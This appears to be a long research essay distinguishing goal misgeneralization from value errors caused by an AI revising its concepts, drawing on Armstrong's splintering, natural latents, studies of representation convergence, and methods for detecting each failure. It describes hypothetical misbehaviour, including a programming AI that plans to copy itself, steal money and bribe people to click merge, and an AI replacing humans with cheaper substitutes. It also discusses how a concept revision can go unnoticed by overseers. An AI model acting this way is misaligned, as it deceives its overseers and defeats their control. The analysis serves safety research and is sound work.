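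Armstrong can rely on this objection only in part, however. Armstrong originally warned against describing a change of features as an ordinary update of probabilities, because the real difficulty is deciding what to do about the missing feature. An idealized agent that already considers every possible physics moves from classical to quantum mechanics by shifting probability from some hypotheses to others, and its calculations don't show when its goal became unclear. Splintering also depends on how someone writes F. A refactoring is natural if the features express it simply, and Armstrong notes that it can matter a great deal whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures".

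Defenders of the two-problem view have a better reply, which doesn't rely on F. An overseer who runs the old and new machines on the same batch gets 0 errors from one and 20 from the other, however anyone describes their features. This comparison still distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the system but, as with Gemma's refusals, it doesn't show that the system revised a concept.

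It is still unknown whether one method will work for both failures, as Armstrong acknowledges. When Filan asked on AXRP whether work on classifying pictures of faces would be very informative about extending a concept like legal equality, Armstrong answered that this was a practical question, not a theoretical one. Four years later, Armstrong called the decision to group these problems together a judgement call and the crux of the programme, which might succeed quickly or break down into "disparate disconnected problems". One success Armstrong reported there was an algorithm that separated tanks from darkness after training on pictures in which every tank stood under a cloudy sky, though a tank in sunshine is not much further along the continuum than a repainted car.

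## Whether concepts that carry values survive better understanding

How much concept revision matters depends on how often improving a system's world model disrupts the concepts its goal uses. If concepts such as "person" and "harm" still apply to the same things as the system learns more, revision will disrupt few goals, and the main danger is a goal that was wrong from the start. If such concepts rarely survive, even a goal that training got exactly right may fail later, making concept revision the larger danger.

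Temperature is a good example of a concept that should survive better understanding. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) considers a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so after a short time the only useful information left is what collisions can't change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it comes from the gas and not from the observer's mind. A system that learned more physics would therefore still have a reason to use something like temperature.

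### Natural latents

A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's latents are sure to have a translation in another model. Their theorem covers any two models, so it applies to an old model and its replacement.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 1,000 times and splits the results into two halves, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The coin's bias, Λ, meets the first of two conditions exactly and the second approximately.

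The first is mediation, which requires the halves to be independent once Λ is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows nothing about the coin and sees 310 heads in the first half will expect about 310 in the second, but someone who knows the bias will expect 300 whatever happened in the first half.

The second condition is redundancy, which requires each half to be enough to work out Λ:

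*H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≈ 0

Here *H* is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. With 500 tosses, the share of heads typically differs from the true bias by about two percentage points, so both halves give nearly the same estimate.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Neither condition is enough by itself. The bias together with the result of the 17th toss would still mediate, but the second half contains no information about the 17th toss. Either half shows whether the coin favours heads, but that fact doesn't mediate, because someone who knew only that would still learn from the first half how strong the bias is.

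Suppose a new model makes the same predictions about the two halves and has a latent that mediates between them. If the old model's latent is natural, then by the theorem it is a function of the new model's latent. The new model might describe the coin's shape and how its metal is distributed without including bias, but anyone who knew those things could calculate the bias.

The theorem holds because the two halves can share information only through the new model's mediator. Each half is enough to determine the old latent, so the halves share that information and the mediator must contain it. The converse also holds. A new model could use a complete record of either half as its latent, since either record trivially mediates. An old latent that can be computed from each record must be redundant, so only natural latents have the guarantee.

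The result tolerates some error in the two conditions. If the new latent fails to mediate by ε_med bits and the old one fails to be redundant by ε_red bits, the new latent determines the old one to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything. The new latent is the bias, and the old one is which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch determines that side to within 0.058 bits on average, and the bias mediates exactly, so the bias must determine it to within about 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit of uncertainty for a pure guess.

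The theorem guarantees that the information survives, but not that the goal stays attached to it. The fish-oil machine could still have worked out which animals its old concept covered, but its goal had become attached to a different concept. A natural latent makes correct utility rebinding possible, but something else has to carry it out.

### Where the guarantee stops

A better model improves on the old one by predicting some things differently, but the theorem applies only where the two models' predictions agree. For example, the ideal gas law and its successors agree at ordinary pressures, so a natural latent for gases under those conditions would carry over.

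Models with nearly the same predictions can have substantially different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which a communication channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a million billion.

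The agents' predictions differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 50 bits, which is tiny for a system of this size. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and the second agent's is empty, with both latents satisfying the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. If the first hundred bits of output matched the input, the second agent should change its mind, and its natural latent would grow from nothing to a million bits.

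A commenter on the post replied that this might be how learning should work, since a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Even if the agent's reasoning is sound, a goal that referred to the old divisions would still need rebinding. Wentworth and Lorell later constructed natural latents in a way that limits the mismatch between two similar models, although they call the limit "mediocre" because it loosens as the number of variables grows.

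Some parts of the world have no natural latent at all. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines exactly. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

### The alien-ontology argument

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) sets out the opposite view. Wentworth's research depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds will use many of the same concepts to describe the same world. Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects it, and that this explains most of the difference between their views on AI.

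In the extreme version of the argument, nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into an advanced AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit. The AI can't follow instructions reliably, because it can't represent what the words mean. If its goal is to keep humans around, it will use its own concept of "human", and may replace people with something else that fits the concept and takes fewer resources to maintain. Researchers who look inside the AI will find only rough correlations with concepts they know. The problem gets worse as AIs become more capable, because their ontologies become stranger.

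Wentworth gives only about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point, but thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable if he is. One reason for optimism, given in Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), is that even fairly primitive tools find structure inside neural networks that doesn't look totally alien. These are personal judgements, and the theorem doesn't supply a probability.

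An AI's alien concept of "human" could be wrong from the start, in which case the failure would be goal misgeneralization. Only the claim that AI ontologies become stranger with capability predicts that a concept will match ours at first and later stop matching.

In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a narrower version of the view. An AI might well have a recognizable concept of an electron, because electrons are part of the environment. Yudkowsky expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they concern what one can do, and most when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because nothing inside it corresponds to effort. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

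Armstrong describes two successors to the concept of temperature, the quantity physicists use and the feeling of being hot or cold. Any careful observer of a gas would have a use for the physicists' quantity, but the feeling depends on having a body that sweats and shivers. A goal of keeping people comfortable refers to that feeling.

Yudkowsky also suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at an intended goal, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either. So although they disagree about concepts, both expect training to produce wrong goals, and neither gives a reason to treat goal misgeneralization as a minor danger.

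### Whether values are natural latents

Another commenter accepted that values depend on how people work inside, but pointed out that human behaviour does too. An AI that predicts people well would therefore need to represent what they want, and probably what they would want after more thought, just as someone predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem does better by knowing the right answer. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have some concept of human values, but the commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own goals to be related to that concept.

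A comment on Wentworth's *The Plan* suggests that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind, and so may the way people's values change as they learn and reflect. If so, an AI could have an accurate concept of what people value now and still extend it differently from how they would.

The two conditions can be used to test a particular value, and redundancy is likely to be the harder one to meet. The pain of a patient who can't move or speak may leave almost no trace outside the patient's brain. Whether someone consented freely may depend on a single private conversation. In such cases, there may be nothing else in the world from which to work out the answer.

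The general concept of pain could still be a natural latent. Millions of people feel pain, and any large group of them would show roughly the same common features, just as either half of a long series of coin tosses shows the coin's bias. An AI could learn the concept from those features and still be unable to tell whether a particular silent patient is in pain. Wentworth and Lorell use coins, dice and gases as examples, and don't show that any moral concept meets the conditions for a natural latent.

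### Whether different models converge

If natural latents are common, separately trained networks should end up with similar concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks trained on different data, including images and text, converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. They tested it on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the picture's own, then measured the share of these neighbours that matched. The share was higher for more capable language models.

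Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks can score higher by chance on measures of how similar two models' representations are. They shuffled the pictures and captions to estimate the chance level, then corrected the scores of 204 pairs of models. For centered kernel alignment, which compares all the similarities between items at once, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were close to each other, but not on how close they were.

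*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast isn't between local and global structure. The researchers linked all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and found that more capable models also agreed more about which items the tree joined. The trend flattened as the comparison required link lengths to match more closely.

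Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute both readings. They found that about 88% of the tree links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree added little to the neighbour test. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction could itself remove a global trend, because it was applied to the best match among many pairs of layers. For one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign, so they consider global convergence an open question.

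All these studies find some agreement about which things are alike. Agreement about how alike those things are is less certain, and some goals would depend on it. For example, a system told to avoid anything sufficiently similar to known harms could change its behaviour if a new model kept the same neighbours but changed the distances between them.

Good predictions don't ensure similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies networks that give each label *y* a probability proportional to exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*)), where **f**(*x*) represents the input and **g**(*y*) the label. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities and use all their dimensions, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. But if the probabilities are only nearly the same, the representations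 can be very different.

To prove this, Nielsen and colleagues rearrange the clusters of inputs along with their labels. One network might place cats beside dogs and another beside lorries. As both become more confident in the right labels, the divergence between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but the two arrangements stay different. They found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They also defined a stricter distance between predictions that does limit how far representations can differ. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

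Even identical arrangements wouldn't prove that two networks represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation because it lacks a strong enough criterion for what an internal state is about. Two networks trained on Armstrong's tanks under cloudy skies might arrange the pictures the same way because both respond to clouds, in which case they would have converged on a misgeneralized concept.

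### Central cases and edge cases

Two models can agree about broad categories but disagree within them. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with many more pictures. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures, but 0.8% among 15 million. With so many pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with one that names the same make.

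Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, whatever the size of the set. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100–250 words. The earlier upward trend in agreement did not continue for recent language models when the researchers ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

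Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to the test, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region when there are millions of items. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still shared 35–62% of their neighbours in the larger sets, so the test can't explain the whole drop.

Those pairs are also a better guide to concept revision, because a system and its successor usually learn from similar data. One pair was the 3-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of the language model OpenLLaMA. They agreed far more than vision and language models did, but many of the closest neighbours still changed. A concept can still cover the same cases after such a change, since one picture of a dog may have replaced another. None of these studies tested whether a concept such as harm or consent covered the same cases in both models.

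*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares the internal representations of more than 40 language models with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models captured the boundaries of the categories but missed people's judgments of how typical each item is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. So a model can sort familiar items correctly without matching people's judgments of which ones are marginal.

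The coin example shows how a small average error can hide disagreement about marginal cases. Nearly all of the 0.058 bits comes from coins that are close to fair. Two batches of 1,000 tosses will disagree about which side a coin favours about half the time if the coin is exactly fair, but less than once in a billion tries if it lands heads 60% of the time. An overseer who tested the concept on randomly chosen coins would find it almost perfectly reliable.

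Armstrong points out that a powerful AI will search out unusual cases. Suppose coins that favour heads cost less the closer they are to fair. A system told to buy them cheaply will choose the nearly fair ones, which two models are most likely to classify differently. The same could happen with edge cases of "diamond" and "person".

How an edge case is classified can also depend on whose concept is used. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives the example of a couple with both a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment. A priest might say they were never married, while the commenter would say they were. An AI that understood both the priest and the commenter perfectly would still need to know whose concept of marriage its goal refers to.

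## Why the two failures are confused

Armstrong deliberately treats the two failures as one problem and has explained why, so critics know what they are disputing. Confusion happens when someone moves from one failure to the other without noticing, for example by citing an experiment on new inputs to support a claim about changing concepts. It is hard to prove that a particular author has done this, because careful and careless writers may use the same loose phrase. But some habits of wording and grouping make the mistake easy.

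### Alike from outside

Suppose an auditor finds that the fish-oil machine has skipped forty barrels of whale oil. It still takes samples and fills in forms perfectly, and for years it inspected everything the lawmakers wanted inspected. An audit of Alice's scheduling assistant would find much the same pattern: a good record, no loss of skill, and now the wrong result. Neither audit would show whether the inputs or the system had changed.

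The usual vocabulary has only one label for such a case. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues list two ways to fail out of distribution: capability failure and goal misgeneralization. The fish-oil machine has lost no skill, so an auditor who knows only these two labels will probably choose goal misgeneralization and waste time looking for an unusual barrel.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

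Writers on AI safety sometimes use "out of distribution" for new thinking as well as for inputs unlike the training data. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the research institute MIRI, Yudkowsky calls operating at a highly intelligent level "a drastic shift in distribution" from operating at a lower one. He expects the shift to open up new options in the outside world and probably new ways of thinking inside the AI. The new options would change the AI's inputs, since it would see the results of actions it could never take before, while new ways of thinking could change how it responds to familiar inputs. A reader who remembers only the phrase "shift in distribution" will miss the difference between these two changes.

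Rohin Shah, who later co-led the work on goal misgeneralization, summarized Armstrong's first post on splintering for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. The summary presents splintering as a more formal way to look at the out-of-distribution problem, by examining which model the AI moves to "in the new distribution". But the summary's main example is the move from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation, which people make because they have learned more about gases, even though the gases themselves have not changed.

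The summary also suggests that detecting splintering could reveal when an AI is out of distribution, but an AI can splinter without being out of distribution, and the reverse. A splintering detector would miss Holtman's classifier, which meets white cats without changing its model, and would flag a chemist who learned the better equation in a familiar laboratory. The summary is faithful to Armstrong, who deliberately makes the same link in his post. But someone who read only the summary would have little reason to suspect that the link was open to dispute.

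A more recent example is *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, in which Byrnes (2025) imagines an AI with two learning processes. One updates its picture of the world, as when someone learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates its desires to fit a reward function. Byrnes describes goal misgeneralization as what goes wrong when the second process doesn't update the desires, and specification gaming as what goes wrong when its updates make things worse.

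Byrnes then puts ontological crises among the dangers of updating desires too little. A desire for "human flourishing" depends on a bundle of associations, and those associations shift as the AI learns, even if nobody changes the desire itself. In Byrnes's next example, an AI considers an unfamiliar action that fits some connotations of flourishing but not others, which can happen even if the associations haven't shifted. Grouping these cases makes sense for Byrnes's question, which is when to stop updating an AI's desires. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to know what went wrong, because "goal misgeneralization" now covers both cases where the concept changed and cases where only the situation did.

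### No list of concepts to consult

Engineers would confuse the two failures less often if they could list a network's concepts before and after an update and compare them. Their closest tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a long list. Researchers then try to work out what each item responds to.

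Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether such lists are complete and whether their items are basic. They compared lists for the language model GPT-2 Small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 items. Longer lists contained some items that the shorter ones had missed altogether. Other items were compounds, such as one that responded to Einstein and broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

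Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A short list may have six items, one for each colour and each shape. A longer list may have nine, one for each combination, so that it can describe a blue square with a single item. Both lists describe the same network. If an engineer made the short list before an update and the long one after it, "blue square" would look like a new concept.

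Lists of the same length can differ too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of activity from the same language models. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the items strictly matched those of a reference autoencoder when trained on a hundredth of its data, and 29% when trained on a tenth. The language model's weights were frozen, so its ontology can't have changed. Earlier studies that Ghosh and colleagues review suggest a milder reading, in which the unstable items carry little information and the lists mostly divide up the same internal activity in different ways. Even so, a mismatch between two lists is poor evidence that a network has revised its concepts.

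One response is to make a single list for several versions of a network. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and measures how strongly each item belongs to each checkpoint. Researchers then don't have to match separate lists, but they still have to choose the shared list's length.

The data alone don't determine the concepts, either. Armstrong gave AXRP the example of pictures showing one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that would sort the pictures correctly. If the system later sees many pictures with a zero above a one, the useful division is between top and bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it needs a different division. So the new inputs help determine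 which new concepts the system forms, and an engineer who asks whether the inputs or the concepts changed may find that both did.

### When one change leads to the other

New inputs can cause a revision within a single conversation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by wandering from one square to a neighbouring one. To continue the list, the model had to work out which words were neighbours. The researchers measured how well its internal representations fitted the grid with the quantity

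*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and *h*ᵢ is the model's average representation of word *i*. *E* is small when neighbours have similar representations. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. As the list grew, *E* fell to its minimum, and shortly afterwards the model became much better at choosing valid neighbours. In a version with the words in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other in a later one, matching their positions in the ring.

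Older meanings can persist alongside new ones. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the normal order still dominated the model's representations, and the scrambled order was present but weaker. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that the new order displaces the old one when it is stated as a rule instead of shown through examples. But a new representation doesn't always lead to new behaviour. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open-weight models often failed to use new meanings they had encoded, and that even the best models tested used new patterns unreliably.

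These experiments involved no goal beyond the task, so they don't show a value error. Park and colleagues mention telling a model that a new product called "strawberry" has been announced. Suppose a shop's ordering assistant has instructions to keep strawberries in stock, and it receives many messages about a phone of that name. One morning the manager writes "we're low on strawberries", as on many mornings before, and the assistant orders phones. The unfamiliar messages came first, but they did no harm while the assistant kept ordering fruit. The first failure was the concept-revision value error, which occurred when the assistant's goal shifted from the fruit to the phone.

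An engineer could easily call this goal misgeneralization, because everything in a language model's prompt is formally an input, and this prompt was unlike any before it. But the old messages also serve as the assistant's memory. If the engineer counts them as part of the system, the only input is the manager's request, which is the same as before.

Learning can also lead a system into new situations, instead of following from them. The tree-chopping agent studied by Shah and colleagues earns reward for each tree it cuts down. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to leave some alone. At first the agent moves at random and rarely cuts anything, so there are usually ten trees. At this stage, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both require it to get better at chopping. Once it is skilled, it removes every tree in most copies of its world and then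 earns almost nothing for a long time.

Goal misgeneralization came first here. The agent's greedy harvesting was harmless until it became skilled enough to leave few trees, a situation it had rarely experienced. An observer might suspect a revised concept because the agent's weights were changing throughout, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it began to count different things as trees. It eventually learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained, but in runs where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it made them extinct and couldn't recover.

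An agent can bring about such a shift without learning anything new, as another of Shah and colleagues' agents did. It was rewarded for collecting apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, and tested it for 200 steps. In the longer test, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

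Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical programming AI that gains real understanding. Its goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code, and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. It then reads the internet, learns that it is a neural network under human supervision, and uses that knowledge to plan to copy itself, steal money and bribe people to click. Its ontology has probably grown, since it now has a concept of itself. But its concept of a click is the same, so this is still goal misgeneralization, in which the new situation comes from a better world model.

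Sometimes new options in the world and new ways of thinking appear together, and nobody can separate them. *AGI Ruin* points out that evolution shaped humans to leave descendants, and that humans later invented contraception. Yudkowsky adds that people also began to reflect on themselves much more and to take more of their behaviour from culture. There is no control group that got contraception without the change in thinking, or the reverse, so the example supports a general worry about capable systems better than it supports either mechanism.

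### The smiling faces

Armstrong described to AXRP a toy case he had designed. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them, and its reward depends on which kind of picture it has. It then becomes able to change the writing on pictures it produces, and unsmiling people appear with the caption "happy". Armstrong said that the change could be modeled well either as the AI gaining capabilities or as it gaining knowledge about the world.

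An engineer would check different things in each case. If the AI has gained a capability, the pictures have changed, but its concepts of captions and smiles may not have. The engineer would list the edits the AI can now make and compare some of the pictures it has produced with the training set. The unsmiling "happy" faces would stand out.

If the AI has gained knowledge, a single concept that covered both caption and smile may have split into two. The engineer would look for the update that caused the split and try to find out which of the two new concepts the reward followed. Running the training pictures through the old and new versions would not show which, because the caption and the smile agree in every picture.

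A more useful check is to show the unsmiling faces captioned "happy" to a copy of the AI saved before it could edit captions. If the designers care about smiles and the saved copy gives these pictures a high reward, it was already following the captions, and its goal was wrong from the start. If the saved copy gives them a low reward and the current version gives them a high one, something in the update changed the goal, and a revised concept becomes a serious possibility.

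### What the confusion costs

Confusing the two failures can lead to false reassurance. Armstrong (2023) and co-authors tested an "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation" on CoinRun and presented the result as progress on extending concepts safely. An agent that finds the coin in new places has avoided goal misgeneralization, the usual failure in CoinRun. But the test didn't change the agent's concept of a coin, so its success is weak evidence about an AI that later revises its concepts, even though the algorithm's name suggests a broader result.

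The opposite mistake makes a theoretical worry look like an established result. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong introduced concept extrapolation using changes in physics, and later said that CoinRun agents had failed to extrapolate their goal. Both remarks are reasonable under Armstrong's definition. But the reinforcement-learning experiments showed agents running past a coin, and a listener could conclude that they showed an AI losing its goal when its understanding of physics improved. That listener might also dismiss the worry about ontology too soon after hearing that a few randomly placed coins in training largely fix the CoinRun failure.

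The tree-chopping agent recovered because it kept learning, so someone who took it as a model for both failures might leave a faulty system running and wait for it to improve. But the fish-oil machine went wrong by reading zoology, and more reading could take it further from what the lawmakers wanted.

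## Detecting each failure

A misgeneralized goal is present from the end of training, so overseers can in principle build inputs that would expose it before it does any harm. A concept-revision value error doesn't exist until an update creates it, so no test before that update can find it.

### Separating a goal from its proxies

The most direct test for a misgeneralized goal is to list the properties that occurred together in training and build cases where they occur separately, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

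In Armstrong's rube example, a few such cases can be enough to identify the learned reward. Suppose the owners want red things, but the machine has learned Armstrong's strange reward, which fits the training objects but gives +1 for being a cube, +½ each for being smooth and not glowing, and −1 for being red. A tester can take an ordinary rube and change its shape, colour, texture or glow, one at a time. A rube changed to an egg shape scores 0 when it should score 1, and a rube changed to blue scores 2 when it should score 0. If the reward is a weighted sum, four objects like these reveal all four weights.

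If the reward isn't a weighted sum, this test can miss the fault. A machine that selects red things unless they are both furry and glowing would pass the test on all four objects. To catch the fault, the tester needs to try combinations of changes. The number of combinations grows from 16 for four properties to over a million for 20, and the tester can only include properties that someone has thought of.

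A test also has to show the machine everything it would normally detect. Armstrong points out that if a machine can see only an object's colour, it can infer the rest, because in its experience red things are smooth cubes that don't glow. The machine with the strange reward would therefore give an object it sees only as red the full score of 1, even though the reward penalizes redness. A tester who used colour samples instead of real objects would wrongly conclude that the machine's goal was red things.

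### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector estimates the probability *Q*(*x*) of each kind of input in training, and raises an alarm when the surprise, −log₂ *Q*(*x*), exceeds a threshold. It doesn't need a list of proxies, so it can catch failures that no tester anticipated. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns to tell happy people from sad people and ends up replacing people with humanoid robots. The training data contained no robots, so the AI's goal could ignore the difference between robots and people, but a novelty detector could flag the first robot.

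Whether the detector flags a new combination of features depends on how it estimates *Q*. Suppose the training data contain 500 red cubes and 500 blue eggs. A detector that treats colour and shape as independent gives a red egg a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. It gives a red cube the same probability, so both have a surprise of 2 bits and the detector doesn't flag the red egg. A detector that counts combinations gives red cubes a surprise of 1 bit and red eggs infinite surprise. But like the tester, it can't collect enough data on a million combinations.

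Most unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Armstrong notes that if time is a feature, everything after training is unprecedented. Designers can tell the detector to ignore the date, but every such exemption removes some protection.

The detector may also miss cases that were rare in training but not absent, like those that let a proxy persist in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis. If one training object in 10,000 was a red egg, its surprise is about 13 bits. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every other equally rare kind of object.

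### Disagreement between models

Another method is to train several models on the same data, with different random starting points, and compare their responses to each new input. If one model has learned "red" and another has learned "cube", they will disagree about a red egg. But they may agree about an ordinary red cube that arrives on a date not seen in training. Disagreement is therefore a better sign than novelty that the training data fit more than one goal.

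The method fails when the models share an inductive bias. Suppose each model independently has a 90% chance of learning colour and a 10% chance of learning shape. The chance that five models all learn colour is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and then they won't disagree about red eggs. If each model's chance of learning colour is 99%, the chance that all five do rises to about 95%. So the proxies that training favours most strongly are the hardest to find this way.

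Designers could instead search for splintering by looking for simple goals that fit the old rewards but disagree about some object. After an update, the search could also find goals that use new features, such as "select palladium". But the search requires a list of the system's features, and Leask and colleagues showed how much such lists vary.

Holtman warned Armstrong that measures of uncertainty prevent many kinds of failure but aren't guaranteed to catch every bad situation before it does harm. A reader of Armstrong's work gave an example in which the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The machine should leave them there, but a detector that examines only the objects would find nothing unusual about them, and models trained to sort rubes and bleggs might all sort them into bins the same way.

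### Why a revision can go unnoticed

People often feel surprised or confused when their picture of the world has to change, and one commenter suggested to Armstrong that an AI could use a similar signal. Armstrong's example of AIXI shows why the signal may be missing. AIXI is an idealized agent that would need infinite computing power. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, initially gives shorter programs more probability, and shifts probability between them as new observations arrive.

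Suppose AIXI gives a program that simulates classical physics odds of 1,000 to 1 over one that simulates quantum physics. It then sees a series of experimental results, each twice as likely under the quantum program. After ten results the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of quantum physics. Each result doubles the odds, and AIXI makes the same kind of calculation when it learns that a coin is biased. As Armstrong points out, nothing in the algorithm marks this particular shift as unusual. Yet by the end, an agent with a goal about the exact positions of particles would have to work out what its goal now meant. (AIXI itself is safe from this problem, because its reward arrives as part of its input.)

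Measuring how much probability has moved between programs is not enough by itself to detect a failure, because a lot of probability can also move when an agent learns something that has no effect on its goal.

A novelty detector that monitored what the fish-oil machine reads, as well as the barrels it inspects, might flag the zoology book. But it would also flag many other books, most of which would not affect the inspections.

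### A bank of old cases

To detect a concept revision, overseers need to monitor the system's judgments. One way is to keep a fixed bank of old cases, each with a record of what the system did and whether people approved. After every update, the new version judges every case in the bank, and a person inspects each verdict that changed. This is the half of the crossed comparison that keeps the inputs the same.

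The check should cover the system's actions as well as its answers to questions. If someone asks the fish-oil machine whether a whale is a fish, it can correctly answer no and still inspect whale oil, as its orders require. A test that used only zoology questions would wrongly flag this machine as faulty.

Inspecting every change is important because the total score can improve while something goes wrong. Suppose the machine mishandles 30 of 1,000 banked barrels before an update and 25 afterwards. The update may have corrected 20 old mistakes and introduced 15 new ones, all involving whale oil. The score would improve slightly, but a person who looked through the 35 changed verdicts would notice that the new mistakes all involved the same kind of oil.

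Some verdicts may change without any update, because many language models generate words partly at random. Running the old version twice shows how many changes to expect by chance. Some of the remaining changes may be corrections, and others may come from a shift between policies that the system already had, as when Gemma began refusing questions. A revised concept is more likely, though not proven, if the changed cases share a property that the system has just learned about, such as coming from an animal that breathes air.

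### What a bank misses

A bank is informative only about cases like those it contains. Suppose overseers choose 3,000 cases at random from the system's normal work, and the update changes none of the verdicts. They can then be 95% confident that it changed fewer than 0.1% of such verdicts, since (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the system handles a million barrels a year, it could still judge nearly 1,000 of them differently each year.

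Random selection can also leave out rare kinds of case. If one barrel in 1,000 contains whale oil, a random bank of 1,000 barrels has a 37% chance of containing none. So overseers should add edge cases on purpose, but they can only add those they have thought of. For example, nobody would have thought to include a crystal of carbon-14 before anyone knew about neutrons.

Even if the bank had included such a crystal by chance, the old verdict would have meant little. The machine would have accepted the crystal as diamond only because it couldn't distinguish it from any other diamond. If a later version rejects it, the change shows that someone needs to decide whether the crystal counts as diamond, but the bank doesn't contain the answer. For an object like a purple egg, the old version may have had no settled verdict.

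The form of the records matters too. Suppose the factory's bank contains photographs of the 500 red cubes from batch A. The new machine can't detect palladium in a photograph, so it must infer the metal from the colour. Since 480 of the 500 cubes contain palladium, it may judge that each one probably does and select them all, so no verdict changes. But on the conveyor belt, where it can detect the metal, it leaves behind the 20 red cubes without palladium. To reveal this difference in the test, the factory would have to keep the cubes themselves, or measure them in more detail than the old machine needed.

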